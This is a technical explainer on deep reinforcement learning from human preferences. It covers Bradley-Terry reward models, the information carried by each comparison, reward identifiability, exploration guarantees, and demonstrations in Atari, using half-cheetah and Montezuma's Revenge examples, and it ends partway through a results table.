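# Exploration and seed variance in deep reinforcement learning from human preferences

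## How an agent learns a reward from pairwise comparisons

Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences is a method for training an agent, such as a simulated robot or a program that plays video games, on a task for which nobody has written a scoring rule. A person watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. A neural network turns those choices into a numerical reward, and the agent trains to collect as much of it as it can. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in its present form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. According to Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a later method based on it was used to train ChatGPT.

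### A robot that has to learn to run

The half-cheetah, for example, is a standard test robot that exists only in a physics simulator. It has a flat body with nine parts, and the agent controls six of its joints. According to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* documentation, the agent receives 17 numbers at each step for the body's height, angles and velocities, and sends back six torques between −1 and 1. A step lasts 0.05 seconds, and an episode runs for 1,000 steps from a starting pose that the simulator perturbs slightly at random.

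The 17 numbers describe the *state*, and the six torques are the *action*. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It is usually a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over actions, from which the agent draws, so the same state can lead to different torques. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$ is written $\pi(a\mid s)$. As Lambert sets out, the probability of a whole trajectory is the probability of the starting state multiplied, at every step, by $\pi(a\mid s)$ for the action taken and by the probability that the physics then leads to the next state. Training changes only $\pi$, but $\pi$ enters the product at every step, so small changes compound. If each action in a particular 1,000-step run becomes 1% less likely, the whole run becomes about 23,000 times less likely.

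The *reward* is a number for each step. The half-cheetah's built-in reward is its forward speed minus a tenth of the sum of the squared torques. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent acts by trial and error, and an algorithm shifts its policy toward the actions that preceded more reward than usual. *Exploration* means trying actions other than the ones that currently look best. An untrained half-cheetah only twitches. If it finds a shuffle that moves it forward, and the policy settles on that shuffle, it will keep collecting a modest reward and never produce a gallop for the algorithm to reinforce.

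A programmer can write the reward for running in one line of code, but it is much less clear how to write one for a backflip. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to train the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do repeated backflips and land upright each time. They made 900 comparisons, which took them less than an hour.

### The loop

Training starts with an untrained policy that acts at random. The software cuts clips from its behavior and sends them in pairs to a person to compare. Each pair is a *query*, and the person's answer is a *label*. On the robot tasks, a quarter of all the comparisons in a run come from this stage. After that, three processes run in parallel and pass their results to one another.

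In one of them, the agent acts in the simulator and trains on the reward predicted by the *reward model*, the neural network fitted to the labels. It never receives the *true reward*, which the labels reflect. Because the predicted reward keeps changing during training, Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, which had worked with changing rewards before. They used trust region policy optimization for the robots and advantage actor-critic for Atari games. They also gave the agent a small bonus for keeping its policy random.

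Meanwhile, the software keeps drawing pairs of clips from the agent's trajectories. On the robot tasks, a clip lasts 1.5 seconds, which is 30 steps for the half-cheetah. The person can choose either clip, call a tie, or say they can't tell. The system discards the query if they can't tell. For the half-cheetah, the only instruction was that the robot should move to the right as fast as possible. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer a query.

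The remaining process fits the reward model to the labels gathered so far and passes the new version to the agent. The agent's behaviour then changes, which produces different clips to compare, and the cycle repeats. The labelling rate is high at first and then falls. On the robot tasks, it has halved after two million frames.

With 700 labels, covering 1,400 clips or about 35 minutes of behaviour, a robot agent nearly matched one trained directly on the true reward. Results on Atari were less consistent. With 5,500 labels from people, agents learned most of the seven games to some degree, but the Q\*bert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

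Earlier systems also learned from comparisons, but they typically assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features, and some asked people to judge whole trajectories. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes the 2017 system as the first to use a deep network for the learned reward.

### From labels to a reward

Write $\hat r(s,a)$ for the reward that the model predicts for one step, and $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the sum of those predictions over a clip $\sigma$. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952, turns two totals into a probability that the person prefers the first clip:

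$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}+e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

Only the difference between the totals matters, and that difference equals the log-odds of the preference. Chess ratings work in much the same way.

Suppose the model predicts a reward of 0.10 per step for a clip in which the half-cheetah runs and 0.05 per step for one in which it stumbles. Over 30 steps, the rewards total 3.0 and 1.5, a difference of 1.5. The predicted probability that the person picks the running clip is therefore $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or about 0.82.

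Fitting the model means choosing $\hat r$ to make the observed labels likely. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss over the database $\mathcal D$ of labelled pairs:

$$\mathcal L(\hat r)=-\sum_{\text{pairs in }\mathcal D}\ \sum_{i=1}^{2}\mu_i\log\hat P_i$$

Here $\hat P_1$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip, and $\hat P_2=1-\hat P_1$. The label sets the weights $\mu_i$, which are 1 for the chosen clip and 0 for the other, or 0.5 for each in a tie. In the example, the pair adds 0.20 to the loss if the person picks the runner and 1.70 if they pick the stumbler. Each update raises the predicted total of the chosen clip and lowers the other. The gradient is larger when the label is less expected, with a magnitude of 0.82 if the person picks the stumbler and 0.18 if they pick the runner. A tie pulls the two totals together. Pairs vary widely in how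 informative they are, and some provide almost no information.

People occasionally pick the worse clip even when the difference is obvious. At a difference of 10 in predicted reward, the formula gives the worse clip about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being picked, so a single wrong click adds 10 to the loss and pulls the predicted rewards sharply toward the mistake. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the person answers uniformly at random 10% of the time, which replaces $\hat P$ with $0.9\hat P+0.05$. This lowers the 0.82 in the example only to 0.79, but the wrong click now adds about 3 to the loss instead of 10 and barely changes the model.

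The 2017 system also fitted an *ensemble* of reward models for the same task, usually three. Each model's training set is drawn from the database with replacement, so some comparisons appear more than once and others not at all. The agent trains on the average of the three models' rewards. The models should agree where the labels determine the reward and can differ where they don't, so the system used their disagreement as a rough measure of uncertainty when deciding which clips to show. The measure is rough because three similar networks trained on overlapping data can make the same mistake.

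Adding 5 to the predicted reward of every step raises both clip totals by the same amount, so the labels cannot determine which reward value should be zero. The system therefore normalises each model's output before averaging, and the agent trains on rewards with a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation (1 for the robots, 0.05 for Atari). The scale matters because the bonus for randomness is a fixed quantity added to the reward, so doubling the reward halves the bonus's relative weight.

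### Programs that stand in for the person

Most experiments replace the human with a *synthetic labeller*, a program that has access to the true reward. It adds up this reward over each clip and picks the clip with the larger total. The agent still receives only the labels.

In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for these methods, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain why researchers use synthetic labellers. Testing many algorithms with real people takes too long, and researchers can't score the trained agent against the reward in a person's head because they have no direct access to it. With a synthetic labeller, they can train the agent on labels and then measure how much true reward it earns.

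A labeller that is always right makes the task unrealistically easy, however. B-Pref's labeller can instead follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference multiplied by a constant $\beta$, so that $\beta=0$ gives random answers and a very large $\beta$ gives perfect ones. It can also flip 10% of its answers, declare ties, skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything good, or give more weight to the end of a clip. Both algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested did fairly well with correct labels but often poorly with wrong ones, so success with a perfect labeller is weak evidence that an algorithm will work when labels contain errors.

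On the 2017 robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels did better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour an upright robot, which turned out to be a useful hint. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the same method averaged 78.6 with synthetic labels and 75.5 with human ones over seven datasets of recorded robot behaviour. The entire drop came from two datasets of a walking robot, and on one of them the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8.

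### What people use in 2025 and 2026

The reward model has stayed in use longer than the rest of the 2017 system, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still treats it as the standard design. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) switched the agent to soft actor-critic, an algorithm that stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly. Stored rewards become out of date whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recomputes all of them after each update. It also lets the agent explore before the first query, because clips from a random policy are hard to judge.

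Current work in simulated robotics mostly builds on that method. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) keep the Bradley-Terry loss, the early exploration, soft actor-critic and the recomputed rewards, and extend them to several labellers with conflicting aims. In *CoRe*, Ni, Lu and Cai (2026) replace the person with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that can compare videos, and add the learned reward to one that a language model writes as code. Other researchers doubt that comparisons are the right feedback to collect. A comparison can't record that both clips are bad, so in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) have people rate single trajectories instead.

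Language model training uses the same loss in a simpler setting. As Lambert describes it, the prompt takes the place of the state, the whole response is one action, and the response gets a single reward. The policy also starts as a capable pretrained model rather than acting at random, and a penalty keeps it from straying too far from that model. Learning from preferences is now one of several training stages, alongside reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

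### Policy entropy and seeds

*Policy entropy* measures how random the policy's choice of action is. For a state $s$ it is

$$\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the same formula for language models, where the actions are tokens (pieces of words). A policy that picks among four actions with equal probability has entropy $\log 4$, about 1.39. The entropy is 0.17 if the policy picks one action 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, and zero if it always picks the same action.

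The half-cheetah's torques are continuous, so entropy is computed with an integral instead of a sum, and zero entropy no longer means that the policy always picks the same action. A normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ has entropy $\log\sigma+1.42$, which falls by 0.69 each time $\sigma$ halves and can become negative. Low entropy is not a problem if the robot already runs well. Low entropy before the robot has learned good behaviour is called *entropy collapse*.

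Many other parts of a run are random, including the initial weights of the networks, the starting pose, and the choice of clips. The computer generates all of these from one starting number, the *seed*. Comparing runs that differ only in their seed shows how much of a result was luck. Christiano and colleagues averaged five runs for each robot task with synthetic labels, but each of their curves for human labels shows a single run, so their comparison of the two kinds of labels is weaker than it looks.

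### The policy and the reward model train each other

The policy produces the clips, the labels on those clips train the reward model, and the reward model trains the next policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the simulator defines the reward, so it doesn't depend on which clips the policy produces. If the half-cheetah gallops once by accident, the simulator immediately gives the correct reward. With a learned reward, the agent instead receives the model's prediction for a movement it has no data on. A person can correct that prediction only if the gallop appears in a clip chosen for comparison, and Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

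Suppose the half-cheetah tips onto its back early in training and finds that it can scoot forward that way. The clips then show scooting, so the reward model learns from the labels to tell fast scooting from slow, and its prediction for upright running is a guess. If the guess is too high and the agent still explores enough to notice, the agent will try running, the person will compare clips of it, and training on those labels will lower the guess. If the guess is too low, training steers the agent away from running, so the person never labels clips of it and the error lasts.

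In the 2017 experiments, when Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout, the agent performed poorly because it moved on to situations that the labels had not covered. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical rallies. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for this problem. Unless the reward model can represent the person's reward exactly, the version that best fits the starting policy's behaviour is generally not the one that best fits a later policy's behaviour, however many labels are collected on the starting policy.

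Language models show a similar effect. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated labeller to compare labelling responses from the starting model with labelling responses from the model as it trained. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the best version of the second approach matched what the first reached with 200,000. That version also chose its queries by the reward model's uncertainty and included a fix for a late drop in performance, so the gain can't be attributed to fresh labels alone.

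Collecting labels throughout training keeps the comparisons focused on the agent's current behavior. If that behavior has narrowed to scooting, the new labels will cover only scooting.

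## How much one comparison reveals about the reward

A label gives information only about the ways in which its two clips differ, so collecting more labels on scooting does not correct the predicted reward for running. A short calculation shows how much information one label gives.

### The information in one label

Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and uprightness. Let $w$ be the list of unknown weights, and let $D$ be the *feature difference*, which is each feature's total over the first clip minus its total over the second. The clips' total rewards then differ by $w\cdot D$, the sum of each weight times the difference in its feature. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person picks the first clip with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-w\cdot D})$.

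Let $y$ be 1 if the person picks the first clip and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the label, which is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, has the gradient $(y-p)D$ with respect to the weights. This is the push that one label gives to the fitted weights. At the true weights the pushes average zero, and their variance is the *Fisher information*, which measures how well a label separates the true weights from nearby ones:

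$$I=p(1-p)\,D D^{\top}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the answer. It is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely and close to zero when one is almost certain. $DD^{\top}$ ("D times D-transpose") is a square table whose entry for features $i$ and $j$ is $D_iD_j$.

The information from independent labels adds up. With many labels, the errors in the estimated weights are approximately normally distributed, and their covariance matrix is the inverse of the total information. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) sets out this result for reward models of text. With a single feature, the standard error is one over the square root of the total information.

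Shen and colleagues apply the formula to the last layer of a neural reward model, which takes a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers compute rather than hand-made ones. This is an approximation, because the labels usually train the earlier layers too.

If two clips agree in a feature, its entry in $D$ is zero, and so are its row and column in the table. Labels for such pairs can't reveal the feature's weight, however many are collected. Nearly identical clips have a small $D$ in every feature, and the information shrinks with the square of the difference. A comparison also reveals little when one clip is much better than the other, because the answer is so predictable that $p(1-p)$ falls faster than $D^2$ grows. A chess game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player's rating for the same reason.

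### An example with one feature, then two

In this example, speed is the only feature and its true weight is 1. The table is for 700 labels, as in Christiano and colleagues' robot experiments, and every pair has the same speed difference.

| Speed difference $D$ | Chance that the person picks the faster clip | Information per label | Standard error of the weight after 700 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
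| 0 | 50% | 0 | unlimited |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.0025 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.085 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 0.057 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.089 | 0.13 |

With a standard error of 0.76 on a weight of 1, the estimate is nearly useless because we can't rule out that the person prefers slow clips. Matching the precision of the $D=1$ row with pairs that differ by only 0.1 would take about 55,000 labels.

Information peaks at $D=2.4$, where the person picks the faster clip 92% of the time, so the best pair for measuring this weight has a fairly predictable answer. That figure assumes $w=1$. In general the peak is at $w\cdot D=2.4$, and $w$ is unknown. The best choice of comparisons therefore depends on the quantities they are supposed to measure, a problem statisticians call *local optimality*. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) studies locally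 optimal designs.

The bottom row is somewhat optimistic. At $D=6$, 700 labels contain fewer than two upsets on average, and about 18% of the time they contain none. With no upsets, the likelihood keeps rising as the fitted weight grows, so there is no finite estimate.

Such pairs do quickly show whether the weight is positive or negative. One label at $D=6$ in favour of the faster clip is about 400 times as likely under a weight of 1 as under a weight of −1. At $D=0.1$ the ratio is only 1.1. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proved a lower bound on the number of labels needed to tell which of two options is better. For an error rate of at most 5%, the bound is 324 labels at a reward gap of 0.1 and 4 at a gap of 1. A comparison of galloping with lying still therefore shows at once that galloping is better, but gives very little information about how much better.

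Now add a second feature, "upright", with a true weight of 1. Suppose the half-cheetah is on its back in every clip, so that each pair differs by 1 in speed and by 0 in uprightness. After 700 labels the total information is

$$\begin{pmatrix}138&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The standard error for speed is still 0.085, but the matrix has no inverse, and the labels don't constrain the weight on uprightness. They are exactly as likely if that weight is 1, 0 or −50. The network's predictions for an upright robot come from its initial weights and how it happens to generalise.

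Ten comparisons between clips of equal speed that differ by 1 in uprightness would reduce the standard error of the uprightness weight to 0.71, slightly lower than 700 labels achieve for the speed weight at $D=0.1$. A hundred such comparisons would reduce it to 0.23.

The features must also vary separately from each other. If the faster clip is always more upright by the same amount, then $D=(1,1)$ for every pair and all four entries of the matrix are equal. The labels then determine only the sum of the two weights, so they can't distinguish a person who wants speed from one who wants good posture. That difference matters once the robot finds a fast way to move on its back.

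### An uncertain answer is not always an informative one

If a person compares a clip with itself, the label is equally likely to go either way, which makes it as unpredictable as possible. But it gives no information about the reward, because $D$ is zero.

A comparison is more informative when one half-cheetah is fast but on its back and the other is slow but upright, with $D=(3,-3)$ and both weights equal to 1. Each answer is again equally likely, but it now depends on how the person trades speed against posture. Twenty such labels measure the difference between the two weights to within about 0.15. If a reward model predicts 50% for both pairs, those predictions don't show which pair is more useful to label, which is a problem for any rule that selects queries by predicted uncertainty alone.

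A person may also miss a difference that matters. Xing models this by writing the log-odds of the answer as $\eta+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap the person would see on careful reflection, $\beta$ is how much attention the comparison gets, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as favouring the clip on the left. With no attention and no default, both answers are equally likely, even if the gap is huge. The information about the gap grows with $\beta^2$, so for small gaps, halving the attention quadruples the number of labels needed. If $\beta$ is unknown, the labels determine only the product $\beta\Delta$, so a small predicted gap can mean that two gaits are about equally good, or that one grinds a joint in a way few people notice in a 1.5-second clip.

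Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, three options A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People compare all pairs equally often, and the majority prefers the better option in every pair. But the difference between B and C is easy to see, so the log-odds for that pair are five times those for each of the other two. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a single score, which can't match all three log-odds, and the best fit places B above A. More labels don't help, because the fit converges to this wrong order.

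Xing measured how much a label reveals about the size of the gap between two options by reanalysing 31,854 choices in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. A label carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were tied and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. The task tests perception and has correct answers, so these numbers may not apply to judging a robot's gait, but response times take almost no effort to record.

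### What comparisons leave undetermined

The size of a reward gap affects how often the labeller prefers the option with the lower reward, so it can be estimated from many labels. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out what remains unknown about the reward even with infinitely many labels on every possible pair. They assumed finite sets of states and actions and a labeller who follows the assumed preference model exactly.

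Noisy labels reveal more about the reward than perfect ones. A perfect labeller always picks the clip with the larger total reward, so its answers stay the same if the reward is multiplied by 10. A Bradley-Terry labeller makes more mistakes when the totals are close, so its error rate shows how far apart they are. If this labeller compares trajectory fragments of any length, including a single step against an empty fragment, its answers determine the reward of every physically possible step.

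This result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If people are twice as consistent as the model assumes, the fitted rewards are twice as large. The scale of a learned reward is therefore partly a convention. One unit is the difference in reward between two clips at which people prefer the better one 73% of the time. The offset is also a convention, as long as all clips have the same length.

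The offset is harmless for the half-cheetah, whose episodes always run for 1,000 steps, but it matters if an episode ends when the robot falls. A positive offset then encourages the robot to stay up, and a sufficiently negative one encourages it to fall quickly. Both reward functions fit the labels equally well, so someone has to choose the offset or remove the early ending.

Comparisons of whole runs also leave the reward free to vary by *potential shaping*. This assigns every state a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which later rewards are discounted. Along an infinite run, the additions cancel except for the term at the start, so the change doesn't affect comparisons between runs that start with the same $\Phi$. Shaping also never changes which policy is best, so it doesn't matter for training.

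Losing the sizes of the gaps between rewards can matter more. If perfect labels show only that a gallop beats a trot and a trot beats a fall, they don't determine whether galloping half the time and falling the other half is better than a steady trot. That depends on how much better a gallop is than a trot, and a trot than a fall. Skalse and colleagues find that even noiseless comparisons may not be enough to compute the best policy when the environment is random.

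In *UBP2*, a method for simulated robot arms, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) treat all rewards that give the same answers as one class and aim to learn any member of it. That is sensible as long as "the same answers" refers to every pair that could be shown. The unknown weight on uprightness doesn't meet this condition, because weights of 1 and −50 give the same answers on all 700 pairs in the example but different answers on the next pair that contains an upright robot.

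A practical check is to ask whether any possible query would distinguish two candidate rewards. If none would, the choice between them is a convention. If one would, the dataset has a gap in coverage, and closing it requires getting the missing behaviour into a clip. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward for steps that no policy can reach is completely unconstrained. In a real dataset, the reward for a gallop that the robot could perform but never has is just as unconstrained, and a later policy may well produce that gallop.

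### An algorithm that explores through comparisons

Theorists usually measure exploration by *regret*, which is how much less total reward an algorithm earns while learning than the best policy would have earned. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Novoseller, Wei and colleagues gave what they describe as the first regret guarantee for reinforcement learning from preferences over trajectories.

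Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over how the environment works and over the reward of each state-action pair. In each round it draws two complete guesses from this distribution, computes the best policy for each guess, runs both policies once, and uses a preference between the two runs to update the distribution. If a state-action pair has hardly featured in the comparisons, its reward remains very uncertain. Sooner or later a guess will give that pair a high reward and the resulting policy will steer towards it, which is how the algorithm escapes the trap of the scooting half-cheetah.

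The guarantee requires a finite number $S$ of states and $A$ of actions, runs of fixed length, and a reward that adds up over steps. It also assumes that the probability of preferring a run rises in a straight line with the difference in reward. Under these conditions, the regret after $T$ steps eventually grows no faster than

$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$$

with high probability. Four times as many steps therefore halve the average loss per step. The result holds only in the limit of many steps, and a half-cheetah, whose states are continuous, falls outside it.

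The proof had to address a problem specific to comparisons. Both runs count toward the regret, but the algorithm learns only from the difference between them. If both policies scoot in the same way, the agent incurs regret for both runs and learns nothing.

Novoseller and colleagues tested the method on three small tasks, running each algorithm 100 times. The method clearly beat an earlier preference-based method and performed nearly as well as one that received the true rewards. In RiverSwim, a six-state task with a small reward nearby and a large one that is hard to reach, most versions did best with the second-least noisy labels. With the least noisy labels, the agent had more trouble giving up the small reward.

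### Guarantees that grow exponentially with the reward range

The straight line in that proof is convenient because its slope is constant, whereas the Bradley-Terry curve flattens as the reward gap grows. The curve's slope at a given gap is $p(1-p)$, the same factor as in the Fisher information. If an algorithm knows the win probability $p$ to within 0.01, the corresponding error in the reward is about 0.05 near a gap of 1, where the slope is 0.197, but about 4 near a gap of 6, where the slope is 0.0025.

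This flattening enters the guarantees for language models, where an algorithm compares two responses to a prompt. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) adds an exploration bonus to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on labels without a separate reward model. Its bound on the remaining shortfall in reward is proportional to

$$(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}}/T}$$

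up to logarithmic terms. $R_{\max}$ is the range of the reward, $T$ is the number of rounds, and $V_{\max}$ limits how far policies can stray from the starting model. $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$, the *coverability*, is small if a single well-chosen dataset could cover what all the candidate policies do. The bound assumes that one of the candidate policies is optimal. To keep the shortfall fixed, the number of rounds must grow like $e^{4R_{\max}}$, so each extra unit of range multiplies it by at least 55. The paper calls exponential dependence an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model.

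The same paper proves that relying on the policy's own randomness can fail badly. Its example has two possible responses, and the starting model rarely gives the better one. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model has weight $\beta$, ordinary online DPO can stay at least 1/8 below the best achievable score for $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds when $\beta=0.01$.

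Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, argue that the exponential reflects a real weakness of these algorithms, not just loose proofs. Many of them, including the 2024 method, compare a response from the current policy with one from the starting model. Once the policy has improved, its response wins nearly every time, even if the policy is still far from optimal. Suppose two responses have rewards 6 and 8 higher than the starting model's typical response. Against the starting model, the first loses about 2.5 comparisons in 1,000 and the second about 0.3, so telling them apart takes thousands of labels. When the two are compared directly, the better one wins 88% of the time.

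The supporting experiment is less decisive than the argument. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model twice, first comparing two responses from the current policy, then comparing one from the current policy with one from the starting model. After three rounds the win rates were 91.2% and 89.4%. Their table also lists average rewards for that round, but the higher one appears beside the method that the text describes as stuck. The two entries are probably swapped, since the main results show the high value for the other method. The paper does not prove a lower bound that would rule out a better analysis of the older algorithms.

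SE-POPO shows that an algorithm can avoid exponential dependence on $R_{\max}$. In each stage, the second response comes from a fixed opponent, which is the starting model in the first stage. The algorithm trains a policy to beat this opponent, with a bonus for responses that might have a high probability of winning, whereas earlier methods gave the bonus for a potentially high reward. The trained policy becomes the opponent in the next stage, and the process repeats for about $R_{\max}$ stages.

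The proof rests on an inequality. If a response is at most 1 better than the opponent's, then its shortfall from the best response is at most $20R_{\max}$ times the difference between the two responses' win probabilities against that opponent. In this region the curve is steep enough for win rates to reveal rewards. A weak opponent doesn't satisfy the condition, but beating it still yields a policy that is better by a constant amount, so after enough stages the opponent is good enough. The number of labels needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the best reward is of the order of

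$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^{7}\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. Raising the range from 5 to 6 now multiplies the requirement by 3.6. The theorem assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, that win probabilities are linear in $d$ known features, and that the best policy is not too far from the starting model. Linearity is a strong assumption to combine with a curved preference model, although an appendix extends the result to a more general class.

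Seventh-power growth is still steep, and the measured gains were small. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO reached a win rate of 73.3%, against 73.0% for the 2024 method and 72.4% for DPO without a bonus. For someone training a robot, the useful lesson is probably that comparing two good gaits with each other reveals more about which is better than comparing each with the robot's clumsy movements from early in training.

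The exponential still appears in later work. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) sum $DD^{\top}$ over all past comparisons and give a larger bonus to pairs that differ in directions this sum covers poorly. In the example with the upside-down half-cheetah, pairs that differ in uprightness would get the largest bonus. Their theory divides the width of the uncertainty by the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve, and that slope shrinks exponentially as the largest possible gap grows. In practice, they replace the width with an estimate from past data.

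Other results need no exploration bonus. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that an algorithm can follow its current best estimate, provided that a penalty ties the policy to the starting model. The penalty ensures exploration by forcing the policy to keep some probability on everything the starting model might do. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) tightens the guarantee by removing its dependence on the *eluder dimension*, a measure of how often a learner's predictions can fail on new inputs. A factor of $e^{2\eta}$ remains under the Bradley-Terry model, where $\eta$ is the inverse of the penalty's weight. This is consistent with the two-response example above, where following the current estimate can take exponentially long if the penalty is weak. These results offer little help for a robot that starts with random movements, because it has no capable starting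 model to stay close to.

### When the person judges only the total

A comparison also leaves open which steps made the better clip better. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study what an agent loses when it sees only the total reward of a run instead of the reward at each step. Their algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in a number of runs of the order of

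$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,d\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the number of steps in a run and $d$ here measures the complexity of the candidate functions. The theorem requires that these functions can represent the true reward and the long-run value of each action, and that they remain adequate when the algorithm updates its value estimates.

The same rate holds for Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole runs. This is consistent with the exponential bounds because the theorem scales the total reward to between 0 and 1, and its stated rate omits a constant that depends on how sharply the person distinguishes rewards. A large reward range would affect that constant.

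Learning from totals can also take far more runs than learning from step-by-step rewards. The same paper constructs a family of two-step problems with known dynamics, in which the reward depends on $d$ unknown parameters. An agent that receives the reward at each step needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ runs, while one that receives only totals needs a number that grows exponentially in $d$. These problems are artificial, and robot training eases the difficulty by comparing clips of 30 steps instead of runs of 1,000, so each label spreads the credit over fewer steps.

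The paper also shows that fitting a reward model to the data and then exploring optimistically with it never succeeds in the worst case. The fitted reward can be wrong in a way that sends the agent only to places where the data can't correct it. The proposed algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward and the value estimates together, favouring combinations that predict a high return and still fit the data. The 2017 system fits its reward model separately and adds no optimism, so it depends on the policy's randomness to produce the clips that would expose such an error.

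## Getting the agent to behaviour worth comparing

Policies that explore by acting at random produce little variety. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) explain that random exploration guided by preferences covers the possible states poorly, so the clips look alike and the person choosing between them can convey very little. Someone who takes 1,000 steps, choosing left or right by coin flip each time, typically ends up about 32 steps from the start. The half-cheetah's random torques cancel out in much the same way.

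### Games in which random play never scores

Ibarz and colleagues studied the problem on nine Atari games. They included Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because these are hard to explore. Their agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the long-run reward of each possible action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The share of random moves fell from 10% to 1% over the first 100,000 steps of a 50-million-step run. The researchers ran each setting three times, with a synthetic labeller answering up to 6,800 queries per run.

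With comparisons alone, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and in Hero more labels didn't help. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders, jump to a rope and get past a rolling skull before scoring the first points. An agent that moves at random almost never gets that far, so most pairs contain two clips in which no points are scored, and the labeller calls a tie. Each tie trains the reward model to predict similar totals for the two clips, so a model trained almost entirely on ties predicts nearly the same reward everywhere. This gives the agent no basis for choosing one action over another, and adding more ties would not change that.

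### Adding demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues addressed this by recording an expert game tester playing three to nine episodes of each game. The agent first learned to imitate the recordings. The recordings then stayed in its memory for the rest of training, and a term in the loss penalised the agent whenever it failed to value the expert's action above the alternatives by a set margin. The agent therefore reached places early on that random play doesn't reach, and its clips showed events worth comparing.

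Demonstrations also take little of a person's time. The recordings for Montezuma's Revenge add up to about 20 minutes of play, whereas 6,800 labels take about nine hours at the rate of 750 per hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. A fifth of the recordings, usually a single episode, already improved scores significantly, and half of them worked about as well as the full set.

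Some runs also used the demonstrations to generate labels without asking an annotator. The software paired each clip in the 500 initial queries with a random clip of the expert and recorded the expert's clip as the better one. Each query contains two clips, so this produced 1,000 labels. The table gives average game scores for runs with the full label budget. The last column shows the same kind of agent trained with demonstrations and the true game score.

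| Game | Expert's average | Comparisons only | Comparisons, demonstrations and automatic labels | Demonstrations and true score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
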